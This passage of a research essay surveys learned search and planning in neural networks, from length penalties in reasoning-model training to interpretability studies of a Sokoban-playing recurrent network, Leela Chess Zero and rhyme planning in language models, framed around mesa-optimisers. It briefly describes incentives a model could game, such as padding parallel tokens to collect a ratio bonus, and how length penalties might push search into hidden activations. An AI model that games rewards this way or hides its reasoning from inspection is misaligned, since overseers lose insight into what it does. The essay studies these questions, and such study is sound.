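Novelty raises this break-even point. If the rule works for only a tenth of cases and the network has to search in the rest, the rule saves an average of 100 units per case, so recovering the compute used to learn it takes ten million cases. If the task changes every 100,000 cases and each change requires a new rule, the rules never save compute overall, because learning each one takes 10⁹ units, while searching in all 100,000 cases takes 10⁸.

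Training on many cases of the same kind favours the rule, but repeating exactly the same cases can favour search combined with memory. If ten million cases contained only 10,000 different questions, search would take 10⁷ units, because the searcher could store each answer and look it up the next time.

Learning to search also takes compute. If it takes 5 × 10⁹ units and the task changes every 100,000 cases, search uses less total compute than separate rules only from the sixth version of the task onward.

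Gradient descent does not penalize internal search for the compute it uses because, as Vendrov pointed out, one forward pass takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever algorithm it runs. But a written chain of thought can vary in length, and developers can choose whether to penalize that length during training.

### How the charge affects the form of search

Imagine two methods that both answer 80% of questions correctly. One writes a single chain of 12,000 tokens, and the other writes five parallel threads of 6,000 tokens each. A correct answer earns 1 point, and any charge is 0.01 points per thousand tokens. The average rewards are:

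| Reward | One chain | Five threads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Charge for every token | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Charge for the longest chain only | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Feedback helps reduce total work, so a penalty on every token favours methods that use it. A penalty on the length of the longest chain instead favours methods that finish sooner, even though in this case they do two and a half times as much work.

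### Rewarding only correct answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards based only on whether its answers were correct and in the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches without being given examples of either. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

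This kind of reward favors extra tokens if they raise the chance of success at all, and it doesn't penalize useless ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that the finished R1 model had a best range of chain lengths for each problem, beyond which accuracy fell substantially. The model often returned to approaches it had already considered. Limiting its tokens greatly reduced the compute it used, with little loss of accuracy.

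Rewarding length directly does not produce better search. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding a small model for longer responses to questions about images made its responses much longer but hardly changed its accuracy.

### Charging for every token

With a fixed penalty per token, the best chain ends where one more token would add only as much expected accuracy as the penalty takes away. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives this condition and points out that the chain then stops before accuracy has levelled off. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a chain of L tokens has a success rate of 0.9 × (1 − e^(−L/5,000)). A penalty of 0.01 points per thousand tokens makes the best length about 14,500 tokens, with 85% accuracy. Quadrupling the penalty reduces the length to about 7,500 tokens and the accuracy to 70%.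 The paper recommends rewarding length early in training and penalizing it only after accuracy stops improving.

Penalizing length can shorten a model's reasoning considerably with little loss of accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the length of the whole answer reduced the average from 9,988 tokens to 5,146, and accuracy rose slightly. A fixed penalty on each step produced the shortest answers but substantially reduced accuracy on hard problems. An adaptive penalty gave the highest accuracy, with an average of 4,367 tokens.

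*DLER* (NVIDIA, 2025) used the simplest length penalty, cutting off any answer that exceeds a limit. Answers became over 70% shorter, and accuracy was higher than with earlier methods for shortening them. The paper attributes the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor reinforcement learning settings, not to the simplicity of the penalty.

A strict token limit can also teach a model to stop early even when it is later allowed more tokens. Moonshot AI reports this problem in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between training with and without a token budget, and applies the budget only to problems the model already solves often enough. Toggle reduced output length by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. Much of the reduction came from fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations.

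### Charging for the longest chain

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to split its reasoning into parallel threads. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of

0.5 × (1 − longest chain / total tokens),

up to a maximum of 0.2. If an answer has 10,000 tokens in total and its longest chain has 6,000, it gets the full bonus. The model averaged 71.9% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 72.2% for a similar sequential model. On five of the sets, the reported speedups, measured in tokens along the longest chain, ranged from 1.14 to 1.53 times.

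This bonus depends on a ratio, so a model that adds 4,000 useless tokens in parallel to a 6,000-token chain gets the same bonus without saving any time. Lian and colleagues limited this incentive by capping the bonus and giving it only for correct answers. They also had to change how training compared answers to the same question, because when every answer in a group was correct, the standard method magnified small differences in speed, and the model began to sacrifice accuracy for speed.

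The ratio of total tokens to the longest chain can improve without the chain getting shorter, as in *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One version of the model received a bonus for parallel attempts but no direct penalty on its longest chain. Its ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.71, but its longest chain also grew, from 14,100 tokens to 15,700, so total work must have risen by about half, from roughly 18,000 tokens to 27,000. Accuracy improved from 78.3% to 80.4%. With a penalty on the longest chain, its length fell to 14,500 tokens and accuracy was almost the same.

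Zhang and colleagues also examined how much ordinary reasoning consists of separate attempts. They divided the steps that could run in parallel into two groups, parts of a job that are all necessary and alternative attempts at the same thing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, alternative attempts made up 65.5% of these steps for DeepSeek-V4. If such attempts do not use one another's results, writing them in sequence adds no feedback, so a very long chain of thought may contain few rounds of feedback.

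A memory limit can have a similar effect to a penalty on the longest chain. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a small model on the CountDown number puzzle. No thread could exceed 4,096 tokens, but the model could start other threads and receive short reports from them. They first trained it to imitate 500,000 records of searches by a conventional program, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the average number of extra threads from 6.1 to 8.2, the average length from 1,471 tokens to 1,796, and accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. The search became both wider and longer because training penalized neither threads nor tokens.

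When Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct other AI agents, it counted the longest chain of steps against the model. If the main agent takes one step to start ten sub-agents and the slowest takes 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps, even if the sub-agents take 200 steps in total.

This penalty alone did not reliably produce parallel work. The main agent could settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". The researchers added a reward for starting sub-agents, and another for completing subtasks to discourage starting sub-agents pointlessly. They reduced both rewards to zero during training. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated that gradient descent may have trouble reaching a good algorithm if it must pass through worse ones, and delegating work badly can be worse than not delegating.

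On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the group of agents scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that discarded old material when its memory filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gain was possible without parallel work. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the group scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.7%, and the group reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. These comparisons do not control for total work, and the system can use up to 100 sub-agents, according to Kimi, Moonshot's website.

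### Learning from the results of a search

Developers can also use search to produce training examples. In *expert iteration*, a search acts as the expert and a network learns to imitate it. AlphaZero uses this method to learn board games:

1. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A tree search uses these suggestions to examine many positions, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
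3. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the result of the game.
4. The next search starts from the improved network.

Each cycle moves some of the benefit of search into an amortised policy. A single forward pass can then suggest a move that previously took hundreds of evaluations to find. For example, the chess transformer trained on a search program's evaluations reached grandmaster strength without external search.

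Language models can learn from retries in a similar way, gaining part of the benefit of a second attempt on their first. Dao and colleagues gave models a second attempt after each failure during training, but tested them only on their first attempts. Across seven sets of questions, a model with four billion parameters averaged 31.0%, compared with 28.8% after standard training and 19.0% before either kind of training. The extra computation for retries could explain part of this gain. But on a smaller model, training with retries matched the best accuracy of standard training with 31% fewer tokens, even when the standard training ran for twice as many steps.

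This does not settle whether a network trained on search results still plans internally. Hubinger and colleagues expect a built-in search program to reduce the need for internal search. But the network has to predict the outcome of a long search in one forward pass, and a small internal search might help. Better rules of thumb might help just as much. The external search also remains useful after training. Braun's chess program, for example, still played better with more simulations, so its network had not learned everything the search could add.

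It also matters whether the training examples include the search steps. AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its search but not on the steps that led to them. DeepSeek instead used an intermediate version of R1 to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered them, and trained its original base model on them together with 200,000 other examples. The reasoning examples included the steps as well as the answers, so the new model learned to search in writing, as Qin and colleagues' backtracking models did. DeepSeek passed this ability on to several smaller models.

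### Search in text and search in activations

A model can search in the text it writes without searching inside a forward pass. In a depth-first search, for example, it could choose each step by a simple learned rule and use the text to keep track of what it had tried. R1-Zero's longer chains of thought are therefore evidence that training can produce written search, but not that the model's layers compare plans.

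Rewarding correct answers indirectly shapes the network's internal computation. When training reinforces a successful reasoning chain, it reinforces whatever computation chose each token, including any search a few steps ahead. But being able to write intermediate steps can also reduce the need for internal search, because the model can test an approach by writing it out.

Penalizing tokens changes this balance because the penalty applies to written steps but not to work within a forward pass. Qin and colleagues' CountDown model learned to do a step internally when its training examples omitted it, so some written work can move into the forward pass. None of the length-penalty experiments shows that search itself moved there. Their shorter chains could also come from better rules of thumb or, as in Kimi's case, from fewer repeated checks.

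Training would reward internal search most directly if the model had to answer varied problems immediately, because any search would then have to happen in its activations. The number of layers would keep this search short in an ordinary transformer, but not in a network that feeds its hidden states back into itself. If the developers of such a network penalize written tokens but not hidden steps, a long hidden search could become the least penalized way to earn a higher reward.

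## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers looking inside trained networks have found the clearest signs of planning in a small network that plays a box-pushing game.

### What counts as evidence of planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Three kinds of test can provide evidence that a network plans.

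Researchers can try to predict future actions from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. They usually use a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to make such predictions. If a probe correctly predicts that the player will turn left ten moves from now, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A complicated probe could also compute the plan itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes given only the game board or the activations of an untrained network.

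Researchers can also change the activations and see whether behaviour changes. If replacing the activations for "left" with those for "right" makes the player turn right, the information affects the network's choice. This does not show how the network produced the information, because a rule of thumb that generated a whole route at once, without considering any other, could also pass the test.

Finally, researchers can give the network more computation on the same input. A search could use the extra computation to extend or correct a plan, but any process that improves an answer gradually could also benefit, even if it never considers an alternative.

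A network that passes all three tests probably has something like a plan. Researchers have to trace the network's calculation to find out how it makes the plan and whether it compares alternatives.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 randomly generated levels with four boxes each (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). They rewarded it for solving levels but gave it no search program or model of the game's rules.

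DRC has three layers, and each holds a grid of numbers that matches the board. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. The last layer feeds back into the first, so every move adds nine layers to the hidden chain of computation. Within a layer, all squares update at once, mainly using the numbers at neighbouring squares.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence and 74% for a recurrent network without the grid layout. Guez and colleagues then made DRC stand still for up to ten moves at the start of each level. With this extra computation, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels. The recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

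DRC did not have to reuse its layers within a move. One version had nine separate layers and ran one tick per move, but still carried its hidden state from one move to the next. It learned more slowly than the original at first, but eventually solved 94% of the harder levels, compared with 91.5% for the original. On the hardest levels, it solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. A conventional tree search guided by a smaller DRC solved 94% of them, but took ten hours.

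The network also learned during training to give itself more time to think. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues reported that it often walks in circles near the start of a level before pushing a box. The network loses 0.1 points with every step but earns 10 for solving the level, so a delay can be worthwhile if it helps the network find a solution.

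*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured how the benefit of extra thinking time changed during training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, possibly because the network learned to solve most medium levels without the extra time.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a similar DRC network and looked inside it for the direction from which the player will next enter each square and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if it won't happen. A probe that used only the 32 numbers stored for a square in one layer predicted both far better than a probe given the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

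These routes improved with time. The researchers made the network stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks. In some levels, the network first marked an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To test whether the routes affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. The network normally took the short way. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The success rates, in per cent, were:

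| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the player | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same change with random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Redirect a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same change with random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The network therefore uses the information that the probes read. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million training steps. The more accurately probes could read the plans from a copy, the more that copy tended to benefit from extra thinking time.

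### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the calculation in a DRC network with 1.28 million parameters. Each layer has 32 *channels*, grids with one number per square. Many of them each represent a single direction of movement. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square.

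The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as holding parts of the plan. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It marks short stretches of path next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
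2. Its weights extend these stretches square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These can spread back along a path and erase it, which lets another path take its place.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one usually wins.
5. Other channels pick out the planned move at the player's current position.

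All the stretches of path grow at the same time, so the network can build routes for several boxes at once. But information moves only about one square per layer, so long routes take many dependent steps. On a large level, 20 squares wide, paths grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

The third step resembles backtracking. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. Negative numbers spread back along it to an earlier junction, and it then grew in a different direction until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

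Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers get the network to solve larger levels. It had trained on levels 10 squares wide, and it failed on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide because the numbers faded along long paths. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four other networks that started training from different random settings. In the network they studied most closely, the competition between directions appeared after 19 million of the two billion training steps. They cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan.

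### Look-ahead in a chess network

Networks without a recurrent state have to do any planning within a fixed number of layers. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a transformer with Monte Carlo tree search. The version researchers have studied most has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They test the network without the tree search, so it has to choose a move in a single forward pass. The network was trained to predict the moves that a tree search favoured, so it is a useful test of whether a network that learns from search results also looks ahead internally.

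In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has a single winning first move and a known best continuation. The third move is the first player's second, made after the opponent's reply.

Leela represents each board square as a separate token. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land would typically lower a 50% probability for the best first move to 13%. Even the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role would typically lower the same probability only to about 37%.

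One component of the attention mechanism often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, could lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

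These results show that Leela uses information about a future move, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that have two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting information about the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if it compares the two. Cruz also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves inside the network, though those of the seventh were faint. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

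In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break Leela's calculations into simpler components and report that the network reasons about moves in parallel. They consider this consistent with the design of the part that scores moves.

Looking ahead does not always determine what Leela plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer would choose if the later layers added nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker than in the ones Leela solves. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and Leela often played a quieter move instead.

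The researchers then changed the activations in a late layer so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar change raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although Leela failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Leela combines look-ahead with general preferences about good play, much as Wentworth and Shah expected of networks in general, and the preferences sometimes override the look-ahead when the two conflict.

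### Finding paths by doubling their length

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths through networks of points joined by one-way links. The input lists the links in random order and names a start and a goal. The transformer has to choose the next point on a path to the goal.

For each point, the trained transformers stored a set of other points it could reach, and each layer merged some of these sets, rather than following one path at a time. Suppose the links form a chain from A to I. At first, A's set extends one step to B, and B's extends one step to C. Merging the two extends A's set to C. C's set has also grown to two steps, so the next merge extends A's set to E, and a third extends it to I, eight steps from A. Six rounds of merging cover up to 64 steps.

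This method does more work but needs fewer dependent steps. To cross a 64-step chain, a sequential searcher could follow 64 links in order. Doubling takes only six rounds, but if all 65 points update their sets in every round, they make 390 updates, many of which combine long lists. A transformer would do that much arithmetic anyway, but it cannot add layers when a path is long, so doubling suits a wide, shallow network.

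The method also depends on having all the links in the input, unlike pointer chasing, where the searcher pays for each drawer it opens.

Theoretical work supports the idea that a few layers can cover long paths. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer whose stored information covers 2ᴶ steps after J layers of this kind. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that each layer of the simplified transformer it analyses can at most triple the reach.

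What the transformers learned depended heavily on their training examples. Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer model on graphs of up to 41 points. A model trained on simple random graphs, which contain few long paths, did badly when it had to look several steps ahead. Another, trained on graphs that covered all distances equally and ruled out shortcuts, was nearly perfect. A third, trained only on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, could also manage 13 and 14 steps, but no more. The models did not always merge the largest sets available, so their reach grew more slowly than it could have.

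### When training does not find a search

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Adding parameters did not reliably help. Models that wrote out the steps of a search needed fewer layers but still struggled with larger graphs. All of these models were small, and the researchers say that much larger ones, or training that starts with easy problems, might do better.

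*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers could tell almost perfectly whether two points in a grid were connected, but did not learn to do this for new graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests that grids are easier because the network can place their points in a simple space where positions show which points are connected. If so, success on grids may not require following a path.

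Networks can also solve problems that look algorithmic without learning a general procedure. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2025 research by Nikankin and others in which networks did arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb.

### Planning ahead in language models

Much of the research on planning inside language models uses rhyming couplets. To end the second line with a rhyme, a model may need to prepare for the last word before it writes the earlier ones. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported this kind of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

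*What's the plan?* (2026) looked for hidden planning in 23 open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, as they wrote rhyming couplets. It defines *forward planning* as representing the intended rhyme when the model reaches the end of the first line, and *backward planning* as choosing words in the second line that lead to that rhyme. The paper reports evidence of such planning across these models, with some differences between them.

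Finding the rhyme in the activations is only weak evidence of a plan. If the model has just read a line ending in "fright", information about that sound will be present whether or not the model has chosen its next rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses a stricter test, replacing the activations at one position and layer with those from a couplet that has a different rhyme. The position counts as an active planning site only if the output shifts substantially towards the new rhyme.

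Even a model that passes this test may have chosen its rhyme by simple association, without comparing it with others. Aiming for one word at the end of a line is also much easier than planning a long sequence of actions whose results depend on one another. Rhyming experiments therefore show that language models can prepare for a later word, but not that they run a general search.

### How these planners compare with the argument

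If the argument from efficient search is right, networks should use earlier results to guide later steps. The Sokoban network does this when a wall causes it to abandon one path and extend another. But it does not save work as Kiefer's search for the peak does, because it updates every square at every tick, including squares that no plausible route would cross. The path-finding transformers do more work than a sequential search needs. Both kinds of network do many calculations in each dependent step, which suits the limits on serial steps that Vendrov described.

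It is less clear whether any of these networks is a mesa-optimiser, which must search for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. The path-finding transformers can find a route without ranking several. Leela seems to weigh two lines of play in some puzzles, but researchers have not shown how it scores them. The Sokoban network is the strongest candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues say it settles whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist, and in a talk they present it as a "model organism", a simple example for studying the phenomenon.

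They argue that the numbers in the network's channels work like scores. Targets produce positive numbers, obstacles produce negative ones, and the stronger of two competing paths usually wins. But the scores leave out part of the reward, because each step subtracts 0.1 points and the channels do not represent path length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because paths grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first.

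The researchers tested this by giving the network two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer route, even though the six extra pushes would lower its score by 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

The network therefore builds alternative plans and selects between them, which makes it a learned planner. Whether it is also a mesa-optimiser depends on how explicitly a mesa-optimiser must represent its objective. The network qualifies if it only needs a number that shows how strongly a path has formed. If it must estimate how good the result of each plan would be, the evidence so far is not enough to show that it does. The talk describes what the researchers found as only "sort of a value function".
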